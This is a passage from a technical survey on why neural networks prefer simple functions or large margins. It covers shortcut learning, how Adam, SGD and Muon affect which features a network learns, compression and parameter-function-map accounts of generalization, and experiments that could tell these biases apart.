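$$w_{\text{reliable}} = \tfrac12 \log\big[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \tfrac12 \log \frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t}$$

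For $p = 0.9$, the weight on the shortcut initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the other weight, then levels off at 1.1. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the other is still 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The shortcut's influence disappears in the limit, but so slowly that practical training may never remove it.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. In a second data set, they repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repeating an example doesn't change any margin, so both data sets have the same max-margin solutions. The networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut. The limiting solution therefore can't explain everything that a margin-maximizing algorithm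 does in finite time.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that the max-margin classifier can depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that is always right. In their inputs, one coordinate is the label itself. Another is a shortcut that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are noise. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples, so the model had fewer parameters than examples. It reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about $10^{-9}$. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

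The max-margin classifier can end up with this arrangement because the shortcut needs only a small weight. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature. The shortcut gets some training examples wrong, but the classifier can correct each one using that example's noise. In 298 dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so correcting one example hardly changes the output on the others. If the shortcut failed on only three of the 1,000 examples, a weight vector of length about 0.4 could give every example an output of at least 1, whereas the reliable feature alone would need a weight of 1. On new examples where the shortcut fails, the memorized noise doesn't help, and the classifier does worse than chance.

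If margin maximization causes the problem, discouraging large margins should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tested four loss functions that push all the training examples toward similar margins. On three standard benchmarks, all four improved accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and shortcut on which the network did worst. In Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water, this accuracy rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new ones. It rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% for toxic comments. Each figure averages only two runs.

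The two explanations make different predictions when the reliable feature is as simple as the shortcut. If simplicity means the number of pieces in a boundary, a preference for it favours neither feature, while margin maximization can favour the shortcut. For the joined digits and photographs, a preference for simplicity correctly predicts that the network will ignore the photographs, while a preference for large margins predicts that it will use both halves. The explanations also differ on the exceptions, whose distance from the boundary affects the margin but not the complexity of the shortcut.

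Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and can't explain why a network fails to learn better features later. Shah and colleagues' networks are evidence against the first claim, because they still ignored the photographs after fitting every example. The linear task also separates the explanations less cleanly than it seems to, because its shortcut is simpler if "simple" means "learned first". The shortcut is no simpler in shape, but it is ten times as large, which makes its eigenvalue in least squares 100 times as large. Puli and colleagues chose the factor of ten to match earlier findings that networks usually learn shortcuts first.

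### Adam, SGD and Muon

Changing the optimizer can change which features a network uses, even with the same data and architecture. *The Rich and the Simple* compares gradient descent with Adam on data with one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples, at the upper right and lower right. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster. The horizontal part of the gradient is stronger, so gradient descent turns all the neurons toward the horizontal axis and ends with a straight vertical boundary. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient moves equally far horizontally and vertically, so some neurons settle on the diagonals and the boundary bends.

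The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss, and in a matching experiment with ordinary loss and limited data, Adam's advantage was only 0.32 percentage points. It was much larger in tasks that contained a shortcut:

| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, tested with the colours reversed | 66.6% | 86% |
| Joined digits and photographs, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
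| The same, with the digits blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Synthetic yes/no features, ordinary test data | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In this version of the joined images, the digits matched the label only 95% of the time, so the photographs predicted it more reliably. The network trained with SGD almost never used the photographs, but retraining its last layer raised its accuracy to 71%, so its internal features already contained some information about them. A network's simplicity bias can therefore look more extreme in its predictions than in its internal features. In the coloured-patch task, Adam's networks also had generally larger margins on the training examples than SGD's and agreed less often with a linear classifier, so the simpler network again had the smaller margins.

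Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, goes further than Adam in treating features equally. It sets all nonzero singular values of each layer's update matrix to 1, so strong and weak directions move at the same speed. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) apply a simplified version to the two-layer linear network that learns its strongest direction first under gradient descent. With this version, both layers grow at a constant rate, so the strength of every direction grows as $t^2$ and reaches a target $s$ at time $\sqrt{s}$. For targets of 2, 1 and 0.5, these times are 1.41, 1 and 0.71. The network therefore finishes the weakest direction first, and the plateaus disappear.

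A preference for the dominant feature is harmful only if that feature is a shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that gave away the digit, and then tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it concentrated on the digit, which was the stronger feature. When they made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better.

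In another task, a linear network had to translate four symbols from seven input formats into seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 format pairs, and both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. SGD's solution also worked for the other 35, and its shared middle layer had an effective rank of about four, the rank of the underlying task. The simplified Muon ended with a higher rank and failed on most of the new pairs. The difference was similar in small transformers that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. After training with steps that included 2 but not −2, the SGD network handled −2 almost as well as 2, while the Muon network did poorly on −2.

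In the translation task, implicit bias and simplicity bias describe the same choice. Both solutions fit the data exactly, and the optimizer determines which one training reaches. The low-rank solution generalizes because one simple rule underlies all the pairs.

Learning features at equal speed doesn't ensure that a network will learn all of them. Yunis used Muon to train a network on the original joined images, where the digits always indicate the correct label, and the network still ignored the photographs. This is probably because once the network has used the digits to fit every example, very little error remains to drive further learning. In the Adam experiment, the digits indicated the wrong label 5% of the time, which left examples where only the photographs indicated the correct one. The networks were also different, so the two results don't show that Adam is better than Muon at getting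 a network to learn from the photographs.

### More data can change which feature wins

Marty and colleagues predict the choice between features by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of $N$ examples, one can send a model and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

$$J(p) = C(p) + N\, h(p)$$

where $C(p)$ is the cost of describing the model $p$ and $h(p)$ is the average cost of encoding a label with its help. As in Carroll and colleagues' account of in-context learning, more examples favour the more accurate but more complex model.

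Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and then 0.2 per label. The reliable rule gives the shorter total description above $N = 900/0.3 = 3{,}000$ examples. A third model may be more accurate because it also uses obscure cues about where each image came from, which may not hold elsewhere. If it takes 10,000 bits and then 0.1 per label, its total is the shortest above 90,000 examples. The network should therefore learn the reliable rule between 3,000 and 90,000 examples. With fewer, a preference for simplicity leads it to the shortcut, and with more, that preference is too weak to stop it from using the obscure cues.

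The experiments used MNIST digits, which the network had to classify as below or above 5. Colour was the simple shortcut, and a set of small watermarks was the complex cue. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using digit shape, or from digit shape to watermarks in the version that included them. When colour was less reliable, the first switch happened with less data, and when there were more watermark patterns, the second required more data. Across all settings, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed more gradually than the theory suggests, since they could use a little of both features near the switch.

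The close match is somewhat less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measure complexity. They train a network on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label, and add up the network's excess errors as the data grows. A feature counts as simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. The theory therefore predicts which features a network will rely on from how quickly it learns each one alone. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why some features are quicker to learn.

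Compression and simplicity bias predict the same result on Shah and colleagues' original images. The digits already predict every label, so using the photographs too would not shorten the encoding of the labels, and no amount of data should make a network use them. Puli and colleagues' linear task is harder to explain by compression. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits per label, or about 470 bits for 1,000 examples, and the reliable rule, "copy the second coordinate", can be written in far fewer bits. An ideal compressor would use the reliable feature, but logistic regression relied on the shortcut and memorized the exceptions. Marty and colleagues' measure might lead to a different conclusion, because a model with 300 weights needs many examples to learn to ignore the noise.

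The margin explanation also predicts that more data will help in this task, but for a different reason. If the shortcut keeps failing on 10% of examples, the number of exceptions grows with the training set while the number of noise coordinates stays the same. Eventually the noise coordinates can't correct all the exceptions, and only the reliable feature still separates the classes.

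## Does the preference for simple functions come from gradient descent or the architecture, and does it explain generalization?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from networks trained by gradient descent or a close variant, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Several groups have tried to separate the two by studying networks without gradient descent. Their results suggest that common architectures favour simple functions before any training, and that the optimizer and the initial weights then change this preference, sometimes a lot. Whether this preference explains generalization also depends on the data, because a simple function predicts well only if the data follow a simple rule.

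### Random weights and Boolean functions

A network's architecture determines which function each weight vector computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight vectors produce the same function, and some functions have a much larger share of the weight vectors than others. One can estimate these shares by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appears.

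Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up again and again, though ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice if all were equally likely. The probability of the function with rank $r$ was close to $1/(89r)$, so the most frequent one had a probability of about 1%. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) could greatly shorten their lists of outputs. The distribution of the random weights made little difference.

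The theory behind this is an upper bound on the probability of a function $f$:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K(f) + b}$$

Here $K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The bound holds because functions that occur often have short descriptions, so a function without one must be rare. Anyone who knows the architecture can work out the probability of every function and give each one a code of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the architecture.

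The bound doesn't imply that simple functions are common, since a map that gave all $2^{128}$ functions the same probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory only describes what a bias would look like if it existed, so the evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

### Why a typical draw need not be simple

Even if every simple function is more probable than every complex one, most random draws can still be complex, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Suppose each has a probability proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$. A function of complexity 120 is then $2^{90}$ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are $2^{100}$ times as many of them, so a draw is about 1,000 times more likely to have complexity 120 than 20. If the exponent were $-K$, the two effects would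 cancel and all levels of complexity would be equally likely.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters for generalization. They used the same Boolean task but with ten layers of tanh units, because the bias of a tanh network depends on the typical size $\sigma_w$ of its random weights. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the two effects nearly cancelled, and the draws were spread almost evenly across complexity levels. At $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, yet the typical draw was complex.

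They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half exactly, and choosing among them at random does no better than guessing on the test half. When the target function was simple, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors than the one with $\sigma_w = 8$, which tended to find functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. To generalize well on simple targets, a network therefore needs a bias towards each simple function that is strong enough to offset the growing number of complex ones.

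This experiment has a weakness as evidence for architecture, because the size of the initial weights is a setting of the training procedure, and changing it alters both the random functions and the point where training starts. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks without any training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by the chance that functions at that level fit the data. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. The predictions matched the main trends for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they could not calculate the chance of fitting the data, and report only that larger $\sigma_w$ again gave more complex random functions and worse test results.

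### Which parts of a network make its functions simple

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the network components responsible for the preference for simple functions. They gave many architectures random weights and evaluated each network on a grid of inputs. They measured each function's complexity by the frequencies of the waves and the order of the polynomials that make it up, and by how well its outputs compress. Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth, width or weight size. With tanh or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex.

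The effect of weight size depends on the activation function. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, so scaling up all their weights only rescales the function. Multiplying a tanh unit's input by ten turns its gentle slope into something close to a step, and several layers of steps produce a jagged function. Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low at any depth, while gating, which multiplies a network's internal signals together, raised it.

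This result is stronger than the even spread that Mingard and colleagues found, probably because the inputs differ. A continuous function has to take similar values at neighbouring points on a fine grid, whereas the 128 Boolean inputs are all corners of a cube, with no inputs between them.

Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference between frequencies, a sum of sine waves whose amplitudes and phases are the trainable weights. With random weights, its function looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found the result practically useless. The minimum-norm theorem for linear regression may explain why. If only the amplitudes of sines and cosines were trainable, gradient descent from zero would find the exact fit with the shortest vector of amplitudes. With far more waves than examples, this fit has a narrow spike at each training point and is close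 to zero elsewhere. Gradient descent has the same implicit bias here as in any linear model, but the architecture determines whether the shortest weight vector gives a simple function.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used data to choose the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. They represented it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. On four standard datasets of small images, the search improved on ReLU only slightly. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a curve very similar to GeLU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that worked about as well.

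### Exact fits without gradient descent

The experiments with learned activation functions changed the architecture but kept gradient descent, so they cannot show that gradient descent is unnecessary. A search that never uses gradients can. Teney and colleagues cite work by Chiang and colleagues from 2023, who found that such searches produced networks that generalized well about as often as gradient descent did. Those tasks were small, and a calculation by Valle Pérez and colleagues suggests that random search could not manage much larger ones. They bound the expected error $\epsilon$ of a network drawn at random from those that fit $m$ training examples:

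$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1}$$

$P(S)$ is the probability that random weights fit all the training labels, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the bound was 13.4%, and the trained network's actual error was 2.3%. This bound implies that $P(S)$ is around $10^{-600}$. Coin flips would match all the labels with probability $10^{-3010}$, so a random network is far more likely than coin flips to fit them, but nobody could find a fit by drawing weights at random. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error was 32%. A network with no preference for the true labels would have a bound of about 50%, so the bound explains very little here.

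To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD finds each exact fit about as often as random drawing would. If so, gradient descent finds an exact fit faster than random drawing but hardly affects which one it finds. They tested the assumption only on the small Boolean network, comparing an approximation to random drawing with two variants of SGD. They used variants because plain SGD didn't reach zero training error on that network. The frequencies with which the methods found each function agreed closely, with some scatter. Mingard and colleagues cite a later comparison that found approximate agreement on many data sets and architectures.

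*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that randomly chosen networks that fit the training data exactly will generalize, on the main condition that a small ReLU network can explain the data. A large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can reproduce a small one of width $w$ by using $w$ neurons in each layer and ignoring the rest. This constrains the roughly $wWD$ weights leading into those neurons and leaves the others almost free. With $w = 10$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, it constrains about 100,000 of 10 million weights.

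Good functions therefore occupy a reasonably large share of the weight space. Functions that are wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs may occupy more of it, but only about $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of them fit all $n$ training examples. With enough examples, good functions make up almost all the volume of weights that fit the data. The error is of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. It grows in proportion to the width of the large network, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

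The guarantee is still far from practical. For a small network with the sizes above, depth 3, ten input dimensions and a precision of 0.01, the theorem's bound on the error falls below 100% only with several million examples, even if its unspecified constant is 1. Madhow and Wang also allow a fraction of the labels to be wrong, and the network must fit these too. The error is then of order $W$ times that fraction, so for a width of 1,000 the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

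### What training changes

These results concern what Mingard and colleagues call the first-order question, why overparametrized networks generalize at all. They separate it from the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalizes, and accept that SGD may add useful biases, especially by learning new features. The second-order effects can be large. In the experiments with digits joined to photographs, changing the optimizer while keeping the same architecture changed how much a network used the photographs.

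Initial weights have an even larger effect in some training procedures. Das and colleagues, who found the 26.5-point spread in test accuracy across initialization scales, measured how this spread depends on the way a network is trained. For a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the differences between the best and worst initialization scale, in percentage points, were:

| Optimizer and initial step size | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
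|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With the smallest steps and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. Well-tuned SGD, which combined large steps, momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images, removed the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

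Das and colleagues attribute this to the amount of regularization that builds up during training. For plain SGD with batch size $b$ and step sizes $\eta_k$, they measure it by $\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2$. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 multiplies this sum by about 17, while a tenfold larger step multiplies it by 100. With a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, the relevant quantity is $\lambda \sum_k \eta_k$. In the run with the penalty and batches of 128, this is about 5.5, enough for the penalty alone to shrink the initial weights to about 0.4% of their size.

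The functions that random networks compute can't easily explain this large spread. Both Teney and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues found that the size of the weights hardly affects the simplicity of random ReLU networks, yet here it changed the accuracy of trained networks by more than 26 points. Training itself is the more likely cause. Das and colleagues' networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals, so multiplying a layer's weights by 10 leaves its function unchanged but makes the relative effect of each gradient step 100 times smaller. Large initial weights therefore keep the network close to where it started.

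A spread of zero shows only that the scale of the initial weights no longer matters; the architecture still influences every gradient step. The experiments also cover just one data set and one family of networks. In versions with 56 and 110 layers, large initial weights increasingly prevented the network from fitting its training data.

### Transformers and fully connected networks on noisy parity

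If the architecture matters, two architectures trained on the same data should tend to learn different functions. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with small fully connected networks on parity tasks. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Raising $d$ makes the rule harder to find, and flipping some of the labels makes it less reliable.

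Both kinds of network reliably learned the rule for 16 bits from 8,000 examples. There are 65,536 possible inputs, so at least $2^{57{,}536}$ functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them are useless on the remaining inputs. When labels were noisy, the fully connected networks often memorized the wrong labels, while the transformers were more likely to learn the rule. With clean labels and longer strings, the fully connected networks did better, learning the rule for 22 bits from 80,000 examples. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, which protects them from noise but makes complex rules harder to learn.

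Some of this apparent bias is slow learning. With 80,000 examples of 18 bits and a fixed number of steps, the transformer got only 50.6% of its training examples right, no better than guessing. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples, the transformer learned the rule perfectly. At 22 bits, however, it fitted 90.4% of 24,000 training examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, even with ten times as many steps.

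The comparison doesn't isolate the architecture either. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and were trained with smaller steps. They were also trained with a weight penalty and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both discourage memorizing noise. The results are good evidence that the two complete set-ups have different preferences, but weaker evidence that attention or any other part of the transformer causes the difference.

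Parity also shows that a function can be simple by one definition and complex by another. Its rule can be described briefly by listing the positions that count. But it is also as sensitive to those bits as a function can be, because changing any one of them changes the label. Teney and colleagues treat sensitivity as a sign of complexity, so by their standard, a network that learns parity instead of memorizing its examples has found a complex function.

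### From simplicity to good predictions

This ambiguity is central to the argument of Sterkenburg and colleagues. They mainly dispute the last step in the usual explanation of why interpolating networks generalize, the claim that preferring simple fits is good for generalization. They argue that no result comparable to the theorems of classical learning theory supports it.

Those theorems are about classes of models. In a standard textbook case, someone chooses $N$ classifiers before seeing $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the training error of every classifier in the class is within

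$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2.3 percentage points. For a class that can produce every possible labelling of the examples, it is 59 points, which is useless. More generally, a class has such a guarantee for every data distribution exactly when its capacity, a measure of how flexibly it can fit data, is finite. Large neural networks have so much capacity that the guarantee is empty in practice.

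Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the claim that training reaches only a small part of the class of functions, because the same networks can also fit random labels almost perfectly, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017. Training would fail at this if it could reach only a small part of the class.

The guarantees in the classical theorems don't depend on the simplicity of individual classifiers, so a thousand elaborate classifiers have the same guarantee as a thousand short ones. A class with a short description can also be very flexible. The class of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but infinite capacity. Whether a single function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, because any function has a short name in some language. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of single models to generalization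 as robustly as the classical theorems connect the capacity of classes to it. In their view, calling a preference "simplicity" makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle.

### The reply from compression

The most direct reply is that such theorems exist. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022 and related work by Wilson from 2025. In its simplest form, a compression bound fixes a language before anyone sees the data and measures the length $K$ of each model's description in bits. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true error of every model exceeds its training error by at most

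$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a network fits 50,000 examples exactly and can be compressed to 1,000 bits, its true error is at most about 8%. At a million bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for real networks and present these bounds as a form of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds depend on a prior, which is the weighting of models that the language implies. The bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in that language. Lotfi and colleagues justify this by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, but this is the kind of assumption about the data that needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that Wilson's theorem belongs to a classical method that gives up some fit for simplicity, and ask whether it describes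 regularization rather than a choice among models that fit the data exactly.

The answer is convincing but incomplete. The bound holds for every data distribution, and the compressed length of a trained network can be measured, so a short network that fits its data has a real guarantee. But the bound doesn't explain why short networks fit real data. It also holds equally well in a language that gives short descriptions to complicated functions. The guarantee comes from the fact that only a few functions can have short descriptions in any one language, which is again a property of a class of functions.

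The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used doesn't require choosing a description language, because the architecture assigns a probability to every function. But the bound includes the probability that random weights fit the data, not a measure of complexity. Madhow and Wang also derive good predictions from an assumption, in their case that a small network explains the data. Both results support the view that the match between network and data explains generalization, whether or not one calls that match simplicity.

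Noisy labels limit the reply further. Suppose 10% of 50,000 binary labels are random errors. A model that fits all of them has to encode which labels are wrong, which takes about 23,000 bits. The compression bound therefore cannot fall below about 40%, however well the model predicts. A network that doesn't fit the errors, like the one in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, doesn't need to encode them. Compression bounds are therefore better suited to simplicity bias without interpolation than to exact fits of noisy data.

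Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the missing assumption. They find the claim that the world is simple too strong to explain much. The simplicity might instead come partly from how people collect and organize data, or it might hold only in particular domains.

Teney and colleagues' results with learned activation functions support the last possibility. When they trained networks to predict an image's class number as a quantity instead of choosing a class, networks with learned activation functions did noticeably better than ReLU networks and computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. In tabular data, a small change in the input, such as from one day of the week to the next, can change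 the correct answer abruptly, and networks biased toward smooth functions are slow to learn these abrupt changes.

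## Which experiments could tell the two biases apart?

A low test error cannot show which bias a network has, because a network can reach it in several ways. It may have learned a function that fits every label exactly and predicts well, or a simple function that does not fit the noise. On symmetric data like Lyu and colleagues', the exact fit is itself simple, so both biases favour the same result. If a weight penalty kept the network from fitting the noise, neither bias is needed to explain the low error.

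In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) recommends predicting what observable pattern a suspected mechanism would produce in a trained network, then designing an experiment to look for it. One of the paper's examples is a margin that keeps growing after the training error reaches zero.

### When fitting the noise does no harm

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that test error often does not rise once a network begins to fit noise. A low test error therefore does not show that the network has not fitted the noise. They trained networks on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each with a random but fixed label, "cat" or "dog". They tested the networks on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

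In shallow networks and in a network whose features stayed fixed, test error fell and then rose as training fitted the cars' labels. In larger and deeper networks, test error was lowest after the network had fitted every car's assigned label, and hardly rose afterwards. The deep networks behaved similarly when trained with the logistic loss and altered copies of the images. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová randomized the labels of some cats and dogs instead of using cars, the pattern mostly held, although some architectures trained with squared error got visibly worse late in training.

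To find out when this can happen, they analysed a kernel machine in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. In high dimensions, the kernel acts like the sum of two parts. A linear part learns the shared rule, and another part, which makes each example similar only to itself, can fit individual labels. Let $b$ be the strength of the second part divided by that of the first. Along a direction of the data with eigenvalue $s$, the factor that determines predictions on new inputs after time $t$ is

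$$F_t(s) = \frac{s}{s + b}\left(1 - e^{-t(s+b)}\right)$$

As $t$ grows, the machine fits every label exactly, whatever the value of $b$. But the final factor, $s/(s+b)$, still depends on $b$, so different kernels make different predictions on new inputs. The phase diagram has a single boundary:

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

With 20% random labels, the boundary $b_c$ is about 1.45. Below it, test error eventually rises, so stopping early helps. Above it, test error keeps falling until the model fits the training data exactly, but other kernels would do better. At the boundary, the exact fit gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any point in training. The boundary doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or the size of the initial weights.

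In the same model, we cannot tell from test error whether a learner interpolates. A weight penalty of strength $\ell$, in suitable units, changes the final factor to $s/(s+b+\ell)$. A kernel with $b = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.95$ therefore ends with the same factor, and the same test error, as an unpenalized kernel with $b = 1.45$. The penalized kernel still has some training loss, while the unpenalized one fits every label.

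The theory does not explain why deep networks should resemble a kernel near the boundary, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave that open.

### Has training ended?

Separating the two biases by regime requires knowing whether a run has finished, meaning that it has reached a resting point, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. In regression with squared error, the gradients of individual examples also distinguish an exact fit, where each is zero, from the OLS solution, where they are generally nonzero and cancel only on average. Because of this cancellation, an experimenter has to compute the gradient over the whole training set and not a small batch.

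The size of the gradient is often a poor guide to training progress in large networks. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that full-batch gradients shrank during successful training runs for CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT. They hardly shrank for GPT-2, another language model, and grew for ImageNet, although training was still making progress. A small gradient can also mean that the network is on a plateau near a saddle.

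The weights need not converge either. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from evidence that weights trained with SGD often oscillate indefinitely, and studies the long-run behaviour of training instead of a final point. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) gives a ReLU regression example in which the loss was constant for the last 1,000 steps while the size of the weights kept jumping between two separate ranges.

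A loss that has stopped falling for a while may also fall again. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the loss under full-batch gradient descent goes up and down over short periods but falls over long ones, while the largest curvature stays just above the stability limit of $2/\eta$. According to *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022), one possible reason is that the training path has no sufficiently flat resting points nearby.

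Longer runs help, but no finite run can prove that a loss will never fall. It also helps to measure how long the network takes to fit smaller training sets. If it fits 250, 500 and 1,000 examples in 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 million steps, then at that rate it should fit 4,000 examples in 3.2 million. If it has not done so after 8 million, something other than ordinary slowness is probably stopping it. But if the smaller sets took 0.2, 0.8 and 3.2 million steps, 4,000 examples should take 51 million, so slowness alone could explain a failure at 8 million. The main confound is that a larger training set leaves fewer parameters per example, so the network may lack the capacity to fit it.

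### Does the margin keep growing?

In classification, an experimenter can track the normalized margin after the training error reaches zero. For Lyu and Li's MNIST network without bias terms beyond its first layer, trained with growing steps, the measurements were:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
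| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold while test accuracy fell slightly. The extra training made the network harder to fool with small changes to the images, but most of that improvement came before the last row. On CIFAR-10, the margins of networks with and without bias terms also kept growing, and test accuracy again changed little. These results support the theory of late training, but they also show that the margin can grow without improving test accuracy.

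At a constant step size, the margin grows so slowly that a short run may miss the growth. Double-precision arithmetic also cannot represent a loss as small as $10^{-882}$, so training would stop for purely numerical reasons without the rescaling that Lyu and Li used.

The choice of normalization can determine whether the margin rises or falls. Suppose a two-layer network's smallest output stays at 1 while the lengths of its two weight matrices change from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2. Dividing the output by the product of the lengths gives a margin that falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Dividing it by the squared length of all the weights together gives a margin that rises from 1/10 to 1/8. Lyu and Li plotted both versions for MNIST, and both rose.

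A more basic limitation is that a growing margin doesn't identify which function training produced. Late in training, a homogeneous network's smoothed margin doesn't fall even if the network is approaching a simple classifier whose margin is smaller than the maximum. A stronger test would compare the final margin with the largest one a separate search can find.

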